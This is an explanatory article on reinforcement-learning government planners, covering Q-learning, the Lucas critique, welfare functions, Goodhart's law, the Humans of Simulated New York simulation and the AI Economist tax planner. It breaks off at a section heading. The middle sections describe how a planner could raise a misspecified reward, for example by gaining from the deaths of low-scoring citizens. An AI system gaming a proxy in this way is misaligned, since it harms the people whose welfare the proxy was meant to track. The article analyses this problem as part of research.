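# Reinforcement-learning governments that maximise citizens' quality of life, and how the chosen welfare metric can mislead them

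## How a government can learn tax policy, and what it is told to maximise

A reinforcement-learning government is a computer program that sets taxes, transfers or restrictions in a simulated society and learns, by trial and error, which settings raise a number that represents the citizens' welfare. Economists call such a decision-maker a social planner, or planner for short. Each citizen agent is also a program, which works, buys, falls ill or pays tax, either by following fixed rules or by learning as it goes.

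Reinforcement learning is appealing because older methods of studying tax policy have weaknesses. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), who trained one of the best-known planners, point out in *The AI Economist* that economic theory needs models simple enough to solve on paper, that historical data cover only what governments actually tried, and that experiments on real populations are rare and ethically awkward. A planner in a simulation can try an enormous number of tax schedules without harming anyone, but everything it learns is about the simulation. The planners in this field are research systems that run in simulations or laboratory games. Zheng and colleagues warn that their conclusions are not meant for any real economy, because their simulated citizens face only some of the opportunities and costs that real people do.

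### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. Nobody shows it the right answer. For a planner, the *state* is the situation in which it has to decide, for instance the current unemployment rate, average income and budget balance. The *action* is its choice: raise a tax rate or a transfer, lower it, or leave it alone. The simulation then moves on by one period, say a year, and the planner receives its reward, which might be the citizens' average welfare in that year. The *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each state, and training consists of improving this rule. (The word also keeps its everyday sense of a government measure, and papers on planners use both.)

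Chasing the best reward one year at a time would be a mistake, since a tax cut can please everyone this year and empty the treasury by the next. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, deals with this by keeping a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. The entry is an estimate of all the reward, present and future, that follows if the planner takes action a in state s and chooses as well as it can from then on. After each period the planner corrects one entry:

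Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state the planner was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state that followed. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the largest table entry for the new state across all the actions a′ available there, which is the best future the planner currently expects. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten years off counts for about 35% of the same reward today. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves. The expression in square brackets is the error, the difference between the action's value as estimated from the latest experience and its current entry in the table.

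Suppose the entry for raising the transfer when unemployment is high is 10. The planner raises the transfer, receives a reward of 4 and reaches a state whose highest entry is 12. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8, which is 4.8 above the current entry. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore moves the entry from 10 to 10.48. Over many such corrections, the value of reaching a good state spreads back to the actions that led there. The planner usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it sometimes picks one at random because it might otherwise never discover that an untried tax rate is better. In a simulation, this exploration uses only computing time.

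*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reviews an experiment by Wang and colleagues that applies reinforcement learning to central banking. The state consists of inflation, unemployment, the interest rate and the gap between actual and potential output. The action is a change in the interest rate, and the reward is a penalty that grows with the squared distance of inflation from 2% and of unemployment from 4.5%. Of the nine learning methods compared, plain Q-learning with a table earned the highest average reward. A table becomes impractical when there are too many states to list. The planner that Zheng and colleagues built uses neural networks instead, which turn each observation into a probability for every possible action.

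### Citizens who respond

Wang and colleagues' central bank learned inside a statistical model fitted to American data from 1955 to 2025. The model's economy reacts to interest rates roughly as the real one did under the policies of that period, but the model may not predict the reaction to an untried policy, however well it fits the past. Robert Lucas explained why in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), in an argument now known as the Lucas critique. The equations in such a model summarise the decisions of people and firms, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. When the government changes its behaviour, those decisions change, and so do the equations.

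One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that lets firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits on investment by treating each tax change as permanent. Yet the point of using a credit against a recession is that it will end, so that firms hurry to buy while it lasts. In Lucas's model the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

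1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the yearly cost of capital, δ the yearly rate at which equipment wears out, q the chance that a credit now absent appears next year, and p the chance that a credit now present survives. For a permanent credit that nobody expected, q is 0 and p is 1, and the expression shrinks to r + δ, or 0.29 with the values Lucas used (0.14 and 0.15). If the credit is typically off for five years and then on for one, q is 1/5 and p is 0, and the expression comes to 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. For a credit that comes and goes every year the ratio is about 7. Lucas expected the 4.5 to fall somewhat in a model where firms take longer to adjust, but an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three or four is still no guide to policy.

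A planner that ignores how citizens respond to taxes can choose the wrong rate even in a much simpler setting. If a citizen earns 100 with no tax and 100(1 − τ) at a tax rate of τ, revenue is 100τ(1 − τ), which peaks at 25 when the rate is 50%. A revenue-maximising planner that treats earnings as fixed at 100 predicts that revenue will keep rising with the rate, so it sets the rate at 100% and collects nothing.

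Zheng and colleagues' remedy is two-level learning, in which the citizens learn to respond to the planner's policy while the planner learns to set it. At the inner level, each citizen agent looks for the behaviour that maximises its utility, meaning the benefit of its after-tax income less the burden of its work. At the outer level, the planner looks for the tax rates τ that maximise social welfare once the citizens have adapted. This welfare is written W(b\*(τ)), where b\*(τ) is how the citizens behave when each does the best it can under τ. Game theorists call the solution a Stackelberg equilibrium, after games in which a leader moves first and followers respond.

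*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the same system, explains that training both levels together is difficult because each level determines the decision problem that the other faces. A citizen's after-tax pay for an hour's work changes from week to week as the planner experiments, and the welfare that a given tax produces changes as citizens learn. The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, and Rawat notes that this assumption fails when several agents learn at once.

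In practice, the citizens need time to adapt to taxes. Zheng and colleagues let theirs adapt to widely varying random taxes before the planner starts to optimise. *LLM Economist* (2025) describes a newer system built on language models, in which welfare stalled below 65% of its value at the Stackelberg optimum when the planner changed the tax schedule every 5 or 10 steps. A tax year of 128 steps was long enough, and longer ones brought no measurable benefit. Even a run that settles down has not necessarily reached an equilibrium. According to Rawat's reading of the literature, "convergence" generally means that training has stopped changing the policies, and few of these methods come with a proof of equilibrium.

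Two-level learning answers the Lucas critique only inside the simulation. Zheng and colleagues write that their framework does not suffer from the critique because the citizens adapt along with the policy, but those citizens can adapt only through the actions, and towards the goals, that the designers gave them. If simulated citizens cannot emigrate or hide income, the planner cannot learn that a tax drives real citizens to do so. Many other planners are trained with citizens as a fixed part of the environment, which makes training easier but leaves the planners fully exposed to the critique.

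### Turning many lives into one number

The planner receives a single reward, but some citizens can gain while others lose. A social welfare function is a formula that combines every citizen's situation into one number. Three common choices are the plain mean, which philosophers associate with utilitarianism; a mean weighted towards the poor, associated with prioritarianism; and the minimum, which depends only on the worst-off person and is associated with John Rawls.

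In a simple example, three citizens have incomes of 10, 20 and 60, so the plain mean is 30 and the minimum is 10. If each citizen's weight is proportional to one divided by their income, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weighted mean is 18. The planner can add 12 to the highest income (measure A), 9 to the middle one (measure B) or 3 to the lowest (measure C).

| Measure | Incomes | Plain mean | Weighted mean | Minimum |
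|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, 60 | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| A | 10, 20, 72 | 34 | 19.2 | 10 |
| B | 10, 29, 60 | 33 | 20.7 | 10 |
| C | 13, 20, 60 | 31 | 19.8 | 13 |

A planner rewarded for the plain mean picks A, one rewarded for the weighted mean picks B, and one rewarded for the minimum picks C, even though all three have the same information and optimise equally well. Smaller details of the formula can also change the choice. The table keeps the weights at their original values, but if the designers recalculated them from the new incomes each time, C would beat B under the weighted mean, by 20.9 to 19.8.

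Most planners average utilities rather than incomes. Economists usually assume that extra money adds less utility the more a person has, so even a plain mean of utilities gives more weight to gains for poorer citizens. If utility is the logarithm of income, the same small gain counts six times as much for a citizen on 10 as for a citizen on 60. In one of their two welfare measures, Zheng and colleagues also weight each citizen's utility by the inverse of pre-tax income. Choosing between these formulas is a moral decision that no experiment can settle, and the designers make it before training begins.

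### True welfare and its proxy

Once the designers have a formula, they still need a quantity to put into it. True welfare is what they want the planner to improve, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is the measurable quantity they reward in its place. Income is one proxy. Another is a composite index, which weights several components, such as food and health, and combines them into one number. A good proxy rises and falls with true welfare under ordinary conditions, but a planner changes those conditions as it trains.

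The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that central banks began to steer the quantity of money in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each country tended to target the measure of money that had until then kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the worst breakdowns affected the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. The Bank of England's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974) had already found that, from 1971 onwards, total holdings of M3, a broad measure of money, grew persistently faster than its equations predicted. It attributed this to new rules on competition and credit, introduced in 1971, which had changed how banks behaved.

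At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that any stable pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart had meant the remark as a joke and based it on a limited set of observations, so the word "law" overstates the evidence for it. In *Goodhart's law*, he says that the law contains the core of the Lucas critique, because people under control change their behaviour to meet the target. He adds that it also covers the controllers, who like to show that they have hit their targets and may ignore manipulation of the figures.

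A learning planner can run into the same trouble even when no citizen cheats and no official is embarrassed. It tries many policies and keeps the ones that score well. Some score well because they help people and others because they exploit a gap between the proxy and true welfare, but the planner cannot tell them apart. Once it has used up the improvements that help people, exploiting the gap may be the only way left to raise the score. A Goodhart effect occurs when raising the proxy further starts to lower true welfare, and theorists have worked out conditions under which this happens.

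*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three ways a proxy can differ from the true goal, and uses them to build faulty rewards for simulations that include road traffic and an epidemic. *Misweighting* means that the proxy has the right components but the wrong relative weights, as when a government that cares equally about health and income rewards its planner twice as much for income. An *ontological error* means that the proxy measures a concept using components other than the ones that matter, or leaves one out. A government that wants shorter journeys might reward average speed on the roads, which the planner can raise by keeping some cars from joining the traffic. A *scope error* means that the proxy measures the right thing over too narrow a set of people, places or times. If a city monitors congestion only on its highways, for example,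 the planner has a reason to push cars into the side streets.

Leaving a component out is arithmetically the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the line between misweighting and ontological error is partly a convention. Pan and colleagues class an omitted component as ontological, which is a useful distinction in practice because designers can correct a wrong weight in the existing formula, but have to notice a missing component and find a way to measure it before they can add it. For something like public consent to a policy, measurement may be the hardest part.

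## A simulated New York whose government maximises mean quality of life

*Humans of Simulated New York* is a simulated city in which a learning program sets the tax rate and welfare payments while visitors vote on the city's laws. The artist Fei Liu and the writer and developer Francis Tseng made it during a month-long residency. An article from the digital art organisation Rhizome, also titled *Humans of Simulated New York*, presents it as a thought experiment meant to raise questions. Tseng, Liu and Furtado (2017) describe it for researchers as a platform for exploring policy in *Humans of Simulated New York HOSNY*.

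The city's government is the planner, and it is simple enough to follow by hand. It uses Q-learning and has two levers. Its reward is the citizens' mean quality of life, an index that covers only food and health.

### Citizens, friends and firms

Tseng and colleagues generated their simulated New Yorkers from a Bayesian network fitted to census records from 2005 to 2014. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. To create a citizen, the program first draws values for the variables that no arrow points to, then for the variables that depend on them, and so on down the diagram. It might draw race and age first, then a neighbourhood where people of that race and age tend to live, then an income typical of the neighbourhood. The resulting person is not copied from any record but has a plausible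 combination of traits.

A second statistical model gives each pair of citizens a probability of being friends, based on their race, sex, age and education. Its parameters come from research by Smith, McPherson and Smith-Lovin on how closely Americans resemble the people they confide in. Applicants have a better chance of getting a job at a firm where a friend already works, and sick citizens can infect their friends.

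The city has four kinds of firm. Raw-material firms supply the firms that make food and the firms that make equipment. Food firms sell the food citizens need to survive, and extra food as a luxury. Equipment firms sell machines that increase what a worker can produce. Hospitals treat the sick, up to a limit that depends on the size of their staff. Tseng and colleagues illustrate the effect of machines with a product that takes 10 units of labour to make. If a worker supplies 20 units, a firm needs five workers to make ten products. Four workers can make them with four machines that add 10 units each, or two workers with two machines that add 50 units each. As technology improves, fewer workers may therefore be needed to supply the city.

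Firms also use Q-learning to adjust their profit margins and production targets according to how much they sold, how much stock they have left and how their profit changed. The planner is therefore learning while the firms are learning too, and the proof that Q-learning finds the best policy does not cover that situation.

Citizens follow fixed rules. In each step of the simulation, which represents a month, a citizen who does not own a business can open one if they can find affordable premises and hire at least one person. Everyone buys as much food as they want, up to what they can afford. Anyone who ends the month with less food than the survival amount loses health, and a citizen whose health falls below zero dies. Sick citizens go to hospital or stay at home depending on how ill they are, what treatment costs and how frugal they are, and treatment sometimes fails.

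These rules limit what the planner can discover. A citizen who owns no business looks for a job if their wage is too low to buy the necessary food. An unemployed person's wage counts as zero, so unemployed citizens look for work however large their welfare payments are. People have long disagreed about whether generous payments discourage work, but the planner could try every possible payment and never find such an effect, because the designers' rule excludes it.

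### The quality-of-life index

Tseng and colleagues calculate each citizen's quality of life as

food × food_utility + health_utility(health)

Each citizen's quality-of-life score has two terms. The first is the amount of food the citizen has, multiplied by the value of a unit of food. The second converts the citizen's health into points on the same scale. The planner's reward is the mean score over all citizens. If the mean is high after the planner raises the tax rate or cuts the welfare payment, Q-learning makes that choice more likely in similar circumstances.

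The simulation tracks wages, rent for business premises, employment and friendships, but the index includes none of these. Wages raise a citizen's score only when spent on food or medical treatment, so an employed citizen and an unemployed one with the same food and health have the same score. Friendships can lower the score by spreading disease or raise it by leading to a job, but companionship itself doesn't count.

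If the designers care about work or friendship for their own sake, leaving them out of the formula is an ontological error in Pan and colleagues' sense. The designers could add them in a few lines of code, because the program already stores every citizen's wage, job and list of friends. But they would still lack the weights, because no census table records the value of a friend relative to food.

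The planner's narrow powers limit the harm. An index that counts friendship mainly as a route for infection would reward keeping people apart, but this planner controls only taxes and welfare payments, so it cannot do so directly. The same index would be more dangerous if the planner could close workplaces or restrict visits.

### One month of learning, with and without an epidemic

The Q-learning update shows how the planner uses its reward. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose that unemployment is high, that the table entry for raising the welfare payment in this situation is 5, and that the best entry for the following month's situation is also 5. The learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor 0.9. The planner raises the payment, and the citizens' mean quality of life that month is 6. The new entry is

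5 + 0.1 × (6 + 0.9 × 5 − 5) = 5.55

Now suppose that the planner makes the same choice, but a disease breaks out in the same month and takes 2 points off the mean. The reward is 4, and the new entry is

5 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 5 − 5) = 5.35

The payment did the same amount of good in both cases, but its entry is 0.2 lower in the second. The update uses a single number for the whole month, so the harm from the disease counts against whatever the planner did that month. An outbreak that lasted into the next month would lower the entry further, because it would also reduce the value of the following situation.

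A difference of 0.2 can change the policy. If the entry for leaving the payment alone is 5.45, raising the payment ranks first after the healthy month but second after the epidemic. After the epidemic, the planner will rarely raise the payment again in this situation, so it will gather little of the experience that would correct the mistake.

Bad luck evens out over enough months if epidemics are equally likely whatever the planner does. But ten simulated years contain only 120 monthly decisions. If the planner can raise, lower or keep each of its two levers, it has nine combinations to try, and each gets about 13 trials even if the planner ignores the state of the economy. Suppose that an epidemic strikes independently in one month out of ten and lowers the reward by 2 points each time. After 13 trials each, the average rewards of two equally good actions would typically differ by about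 0.2 through luck alone, enough to hide a small real benefit. Longer or repeated runs would help but would take more computing time.

This is a general problem in reinforcement learning. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that depend partly on exogenous events, which the agent cannot influence. These events add variation that slows learning. They show that, under certain conditions, the problem splits into an exogenous part, which the agent can ignore, and a part that depends on its actions. They developed two algorithms for finding the exogenous part, and removing it sped up learning significantly in their tests.

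In the simulated New York, the split would be hard to make. The first infection may be chance, but its spread depends on how many sick people recover. Recovery depends partly on who can afford a hospital, which welfare payments affect. A correction that removed every change in health from the reward would therefore also remove one of the main benefits of the payments. If the planner observed the number of sick people, it could keep separate entries for healthy and unhealthy months, but this would not help in the month when a disease first appears. Tseng and colleagues list the signals that firms use but do not say what the planner observes apart from its reward.

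### Food against health, and one neighbourhood against another

Even if the planner knew exactly what effects its choices would have, those choices would still depend on the exchange rate between food and health. In an example with illustrative figures, a city has ten citizens, a unit of food is worth one point, and the planner can fund only one of two measures. The first gives every citizen an extra unit of food, which adds 10 points in total and 1.0 to the mean. The second treats two sick citizens, who gain 4 points each, and the planner rejects it because it adds only 8 points in total and 0.8 to the mean.

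If the designers double the weight on health, treatment adds 1.6 to the mean and the planner chooses it instead. The two options tie when the health weight is 1.25 times its original value, so a fairly small change in that weight determines whether the sick get treatment.

The designers could not have determined the right value from the model's data, which include census records, state unemployment figures, stock-market data and a cost-of-living calculator. None of these measures how much New Yorkers value food relative to health. If the designers' weights differ from the citizens' own, the index is misweighted, and more training will only make the planner better at pursuing the wrong balance.

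The mean also doesn't show who gains and who loses. If a city has two neighbourhoods of equal size, one where everyone scores 6 and one where everyone scores 4, its mean is 5. A policy that changes these scores to 8 and 3 raises the mean to 5.5. A policy that leaves the better-off neighbourhood at 6 and lifts the other to 4.8 raises the mean only to 5.4. The planner chooses the first policy, although it lowers quality of life in the worse-off neighbourhood.

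The food term in this index also lacks the diminishing returns that usually give the poor some protection under a mean of utilities, at least if food_utility is a fixed number. An extra unit of food then adds as much to the index when it goes to a well-fed citizen as when it goes to a hungry one, apart from the damage that hunger does to health. The planner receives only the mean, although the simulation generates a neighbourhood, an income and a race for each citizen. The simulation's display colours citizens by census race category, so a viewer might notice that one group was falling behind.

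### What a death does to the mean

Citizens of the simulated New York can die of hunger or disease, and the formula doesn't specify whether the mean still includes them. Suppose three citizens score 9, 7 and 2, and the third dies. If the mean covers only the living, it rises from 6 to 8.

| How the mean treats the death | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Before the death | 9, 7, 2 | 6 |
| The dead citizen drops out | 9, 7 | 8 |
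| The dead citizen counts as zero | 9, 7, 0 | 5.33 |

If the mean excludes the dead, the third citizen's death raises the planner's reward by 2. A cure would raise the reward more than the death only if it brought the citizen's score above 8. The death of anyone who scores below the average of the others raises the mean. The citizens most at risk of starving have little food and poor health, so their deaths would raise it.

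Counting a dead citizen as zero removes this incentive, but only if the zero stays in the calculation. If the planner records a zero in the month of the death and drops the person afterwards, it loses 0.67 points once and gains 2 points in every later month. At a discount factor of 0.9, those later gains are worth 18 points, so the planner still gains from the death. Dividing the total score by the number of citizens at the start of the simulation is safer, because it is equivalent to counting the dead as zero permanently. Even this rule protects only citizens whose scores are above zero. Tseng and colleagues do not say which rule their government follows.

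Medical researchers have met the same difficulty in trials with real patients and have not agreed on an answer. *Quality of life at the end of life*, a study in which patients rated their lives from 0 to 10, notes that there is no recommended way to code "dead" on such a scale. Trial statisticians call it "truncation due to death" when a patient dies before researchers can measure the outcome. According to *Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes that are truncated*, a study of expert opinion on critical-care trials, failing to account for this truncation can make results biased, ambiguous or misleading.

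Cancer studies that measure quality of life vary widely in how they treat patients who die. *A scoping review of statistical methods used to report EORTC QLQ-C30* covers research that used a common questionnaire for cancer patients. Among the studies with quality of life as their main outcome, 23 reported deaths. Nine of these included the patients who died, nine left out anyone who had died before the time point being analysed, and five excluded all deaths from the main analysis.

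In *The role of the estimand framework in the analysis of patient-reported outcomes*, Thomassen, Roychoudhury and colleagues (2024) calculated mean quality of life in the same lung-cancer trial in several ways. They averaged the scores of the patients still alive at each stage of treatment, averaged everyone's scores with the dead counted as zero, and estimated what the average would have been if nobody had died. Each method gave a different mean. Thomassen and colleagues say it is debatable whether death belongs on a quality-of-life scale, and that their choice of zero is somewhat arbitrary.

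For telling patients and doctors what to expect, they favour the average among the living, with the survival rate reported beside it. That is sensible, since a patient wants to know both the chance of being alive in a year and what life would be like. The same average would be dangerous as a reward, because a planner receives only one number and is free to raise it by any means it finds, even if fewer people survive.

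Health economists combine length and quality of life in the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies the time a person lives by its quality, on a scale where 1 means perfect health and 0 means a state as bad as being dead. Time after death adds nothing to the total. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of systematic fast-track transition from oncological treatment* (Halling, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) used QALYs in a Danish trial of palliative care at home for people with incurable cancer. Within six months, 43% of the patients in the new programme and 40% of those in usual care had died, a difference well within chance. If the survivors in both groups had scored 0.7, counting the dead as zero would have put the average at about 0.40 in the new programme and 0.42 in usual care, while leaving them out would have put both at 0.7. When so many people die, a chance difference in deaths can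 shift an average that includes the dead enough to obscure a modest change in how the living feel.

### Results from four scenarios

Tseng and colleagues let users set food quality, technology and disease each to one of three levels, which makes 27 possible cities. They report illustrative runs for four of them.

| Scenario | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Highly nutritious food, very productive machines, no disease | Many early bankruptcies and rising wages; quality of life fell steadily but stayed above the Negative scenario |
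| Low technology | Highly nutritious food, no working electronic equipment, no disease | Prices stayed fairly low; quality of life fell at first and later recovered |
| Average | Ordinary food, technology and disease | Very expensive materials, a peak in wages, high and unstable consumer prices; low quality of life |
| Negative | Poor food, no working electronic equipment, a severe and very infectious disease | Very little trade; the worst quality of life |

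Tseng and colleagues thought the low-technology city looked the most reasonable, and suggest that its lower prices explain the recovery. It is odd that disabling the machines helped, and odder that quality of life fell throughout in the city with the best food, the best machines and no disease. All four runs had high levels of bankruptcies and losses, so the cause may be how the model's firms set prices and wages. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the model has limited ability to reproduce an economy over the long run, and write that it needs further calibration (adjusting its parameters until it matches known data) and "certainly validation" before anyone applies it to public policy.

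Deaths could also have produced the recovery in the low-technology city. If the dead drop out of the mean, hunger first lowers the average, which then rises as the worst-off citizens die. There is no evidence that this happened, but the discussion of the runs includes no death counts that would rule it out. A population figure next to each quality-of-life curve would distinguish a recovery from a loss of citizens.

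The runs also cannot show whether the learning government did any good, because they differ in food, technology and disease but all use the same kind of planner. When quality of life fell in the most favourable city, the planner may have caused the fall, softened it or made no difference. To find out, the researchers would need to compare the planner with a baseline, such as a government that keeps the tax rate and the welfare payment at their starting values, running both many times with the same citizens and the same outbreaks of disease. The paper reports no such comparison. Tseng and colleagues note that it is hard to trace an outcome to its cause in large models of this kind.

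### Players who propose and vote on laws

Policy in this city changes in other ways besides learning, and Tseng and colleagues say voting and the choice of scenarios were the experiment's main goals. Anyone with a web browser can join. The program assigns each player a random citizen and picks a citizen at random to propose a law. A law can change the tax rate, the welfare payment or the threshold for receiving it, or it can subsidise, nationalise or privatise an industry. Players then vote, which lets them try to shape the city to their own citizen's advantage.

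The votes are not part of the planner's reward, which remains the mean quality of life, so a majority can pass a law that lowers the mean or reject one that would raise it. Suppose a small city has ten citizens, each with a player who votes for whatever raises that citizen's score, and a simple majority decides. A law that gives six citizens 1 point each and takes 3 points from each of the other four passes by six votes to four, although it lowers the mean by 0.6. A law that gives three citizens 5 points each and takes 1 point from each of the other seven would raise the mean by 0.8, but it fails by seven votes to three. Neither procedure is obviously right. The mean takes account of how much each person gains or loses, which a vote ignores, but a player can vote for things that the index leaves out, such as a secure job or public ownership of the hospitals.

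Laws also complicate the planner's learning. If players approve a food subsidy in the month when the planner raises taxes, the benefit of the subsidy counts in favour of the tax, just as the harm from the epidemic counted against the welfare payment. Players can even vote to change the tax rate, and Tseng and colleagues do not explain how a rate set by law interacts with the rate the planner learns to set.

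How well the votes represent the citizens depends on the players. Rhizome points out that players succeed only by becoming invested in their assigned character, who may be very different from them. Each vote is therefore one player's guess about the interests of someone known only from a census profile. Rhizome hopes that engineers and company founders who play would get a better sense of how their plans affect people unlike themselves.

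Rhizome also takes the unpredictable results as a sign that it would be absurd to let algorithms run a city's operations. The published runs are weak evidence for that. The model's makers said it still needed further calibration, so the instability may be due more to its parameters than to how cities work. The runs also include no human government that did better.

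## The AI Economist: tax schedules learned for two definitions of welfare

In the simulated New York, citizens followed fixed rules, and nobody compared the learning government with one that did not learn. The AI Economist, a tax planner that Stephan Zheng and colleagues built mainly at the software company Salesforce, improves on both points. Its citizens learn how to respond to taxes, and Zheng's team compared it with three baselines. *The AI Economist* described a first version as a preprint in 2020 and the final one in the journal *Science Advances* in 2022. The team trained the final version on two definitions of welfare, so the results also show how much the choice of definition matters.

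### Wood, stone, houses and taxes

The simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid of 25 by 25 squares with four citizens, or 40 by 40 squares with ten. Wood and stone appear at random on certain squares, and citizens collect them by walking there. A citizen who has one unit of each can build a house, which pays between 10 and 30 coins depending on their building skill. In the 2020 version, the four citizens earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. Citizens can also sell wood and stone to one another for up to 10 coins a unit.

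Each citizen learns to maximise a utility that rises with coins and falls with labour:

utility = (C^0.77 − 1) / 0.77 − L

C is the number of coins the citizen holds after taxes and transfers, and L is all the labour they have done so far. Moving one square or gathering a unit adds 0.21 to L, a trade adds 0.05 and building a house adds 2.1. The exponent 0.77 is 1 − η, where the parameter η (eta), set at 0.23, controls how quickly extra money loses its value. With this setting, one more coin is worth about a third as much to a citizen with 100 coins as to a citizen with one.

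The citizens learn to specialise, although no rule assigns them occupations. Those with little building skill gather wood and stone and sell them, while the most skilled citizen buys materials and builds. Incomes become very unequal as a result, and the planner can use taxes to reduce that inequality.

A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, choosing a multiple of 5% from 0% to 100%, which makes about 1.8 billion possible schedules. The brackets copy those of the American federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000. Each rate applies only to the part of a citizen's income inside its bracket. At the end of the year, the government divides all the revenue equally among the citizens.

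Suppose four citizens earn 10, 20, 30 and 100 coins in a year and face the 2018 federal rates, which rise from 10% to 37%. The top earner owes 18.2 coins. The four together owe 24.8, which is split equally, so each gets 6.2 back. They end the year with 15.2, 24.0, 32.8 and 88.0 coins, so the three lower earners gain even though they pay tax.

The planner observes market prices, everyone's possessions and everyone's income in the previous year. It does not observe skill or labour, so it cannot distinguish a highly skilled citizen who works little from a less skilled one who works hard. Its reward at each step is the change in social welfare since the previous step. Apart from a mild discount, these changes add up to the welfare at the end of the run, so the planner's total reward depends on the coins that citizens have accumulated over ten years and not separately on any one year's incomes.

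### Training in stages

If taxes and the utility penalty for labour applied in full from the start, the citizens would learn to do nothing. Most actions require labour and few bring income, so an untrained citizen acting at random loses utility, and a random tax of 90% takes most of what little they earn. Once citizens stop working, they no longer get the experience they need to learn that work can be worthwhile.

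Zheng and colleagues therefore made the problem harder in stages. For the first 50 million steps there were no taxes, and the cost of labour started low and rose gradually. Taxes began in a second phase, which lasted a billion steps. At first the planner could set no rate above 10%. This ceiling rose to 100% over 27 million steps, according to the settings in the 2021 preprint of *The AI Economist*.

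Early in this phase, the planner also earned a bonus for being unpredictable (entropy regularisation), which produced the random taxes on which the citizens practised. The planner began to improve its schedule after roughly 30 million steps. When Zheng and colleagues withdrew the bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because it mistook low welfare caused by the citizens' inexperience for an effect of its taxes. Even with all these measures, welfare fluctuated early in training before settling above the baselines.

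### The Saez formula

Two of the baselines are simple: no taxes at all, and the 2018 federal rates. The third and most demanding is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It finds the best tax rate at each level of income by weighing two effects. Raising the rate on income around 50 coins takes more from everyone who earns above 50, and the government can share out that money. It also gives people who earn about 50 less reason to earn more. The formula is

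τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

where τ is the tax rate on the next coin earned. G is the average welfare weight of people above that income, on a scale where the average for the whole population is 1, so 1 − G is the benefit of moving a coin from them to everybody equally. The term a is large when many people earn about that much and few earn more. The elasticity e is the percentage by which incomes rise when the share that people keep rises by 1%.

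If G is 0.2 and a is 2, for example, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 12%. Governments can calculate G and a from income statistics once they have chosen the welfare weights, but they have to estimate the elasticity from how people have reacted to taxes, which is hard.

The formula gives the right answer in an economy where each person makes a single decision about how much to work and nobody's decision affects anyone else. Zheng and colleagues built such an economy, with 100 citizens, to check their method. The learned schedule closely matched the Saez schedule, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that two-level learning can find the best tax when theorists already know what it is. In Gather-Trade-Build, citizens trade with one another and plan over ten years, so the formula is no longer guaranteed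 to give the right answer.

### Equality times productivity

One of the planner's two objectives multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins that the citizens hold. Equality is a number from 0, when one citizen has everything, to 1, when all have the same. It comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality based on the gaps between people's incomes:

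equality = 1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini

Gini = (sum of |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × total coins)

N is the number of citizens. The product looks like a balance between two goals, but a little algebra, which Zheng and colleagues do not give, turns it into something simpler. Multiplying equality by total coins cancels the total in the Gini index and leaves

total coins − (sum of the gaps between all pairs of citizens) / (N − 1)

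with each pair counted once. Now rank the citizens from poorest to richest. The coins of the k-th poorest citizen widen the gaps with the k − 1 citizens below and narrow the gaps with the N − k citizens above. One extra coin for this citizen therefore adds 1 to the total and changes the sum of gaps by (k − 1) − (N − k), or 2k − N − 1. Its net effect on the score is

1 − (2k − N − 1) / (N − 1) = 2(N − k) / (N − 1)

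Equality times productivity is thus a weighted sum of incomes, with weights that depend only on rank. With four citizens the weights are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0, from poorest to richest, so the richest citizen's income adds nothing to the score. Incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 100 score 20 + 26.67 + 20 = 66.67. Incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 30 score the same, although the second society has 70 fewer coins and nobody in it is better off.

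A planner with this objective still has a reason to keep the richest citizen working, because it can tax them. The four weights add up to 4, so a coin of revenue shared equally among four citizens raises the score by 1. If the top earner pays 24% tax on the next coin they earn, that coin raises the score by 0.24, and the part they keep adds nothing. Leaving trade aside, the planner treats its richest citizen purely as a source of revenue. Some people would defend that, but it isn't obvious from the phrase "equality times productivity".

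This objective does not count labour. Two tax schedules that leave everyone with the same coins get the same score, even if one makes people work twice as hard. The citizens' own utility does count labour, so the planner's proxy omits part of the simulation designers' idea of a good life. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is an ontological error. The citizens' freedom to stop working limits the damage, because a planner that taxes them too heavily also loses coins.

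### Utility weighted by inverse income

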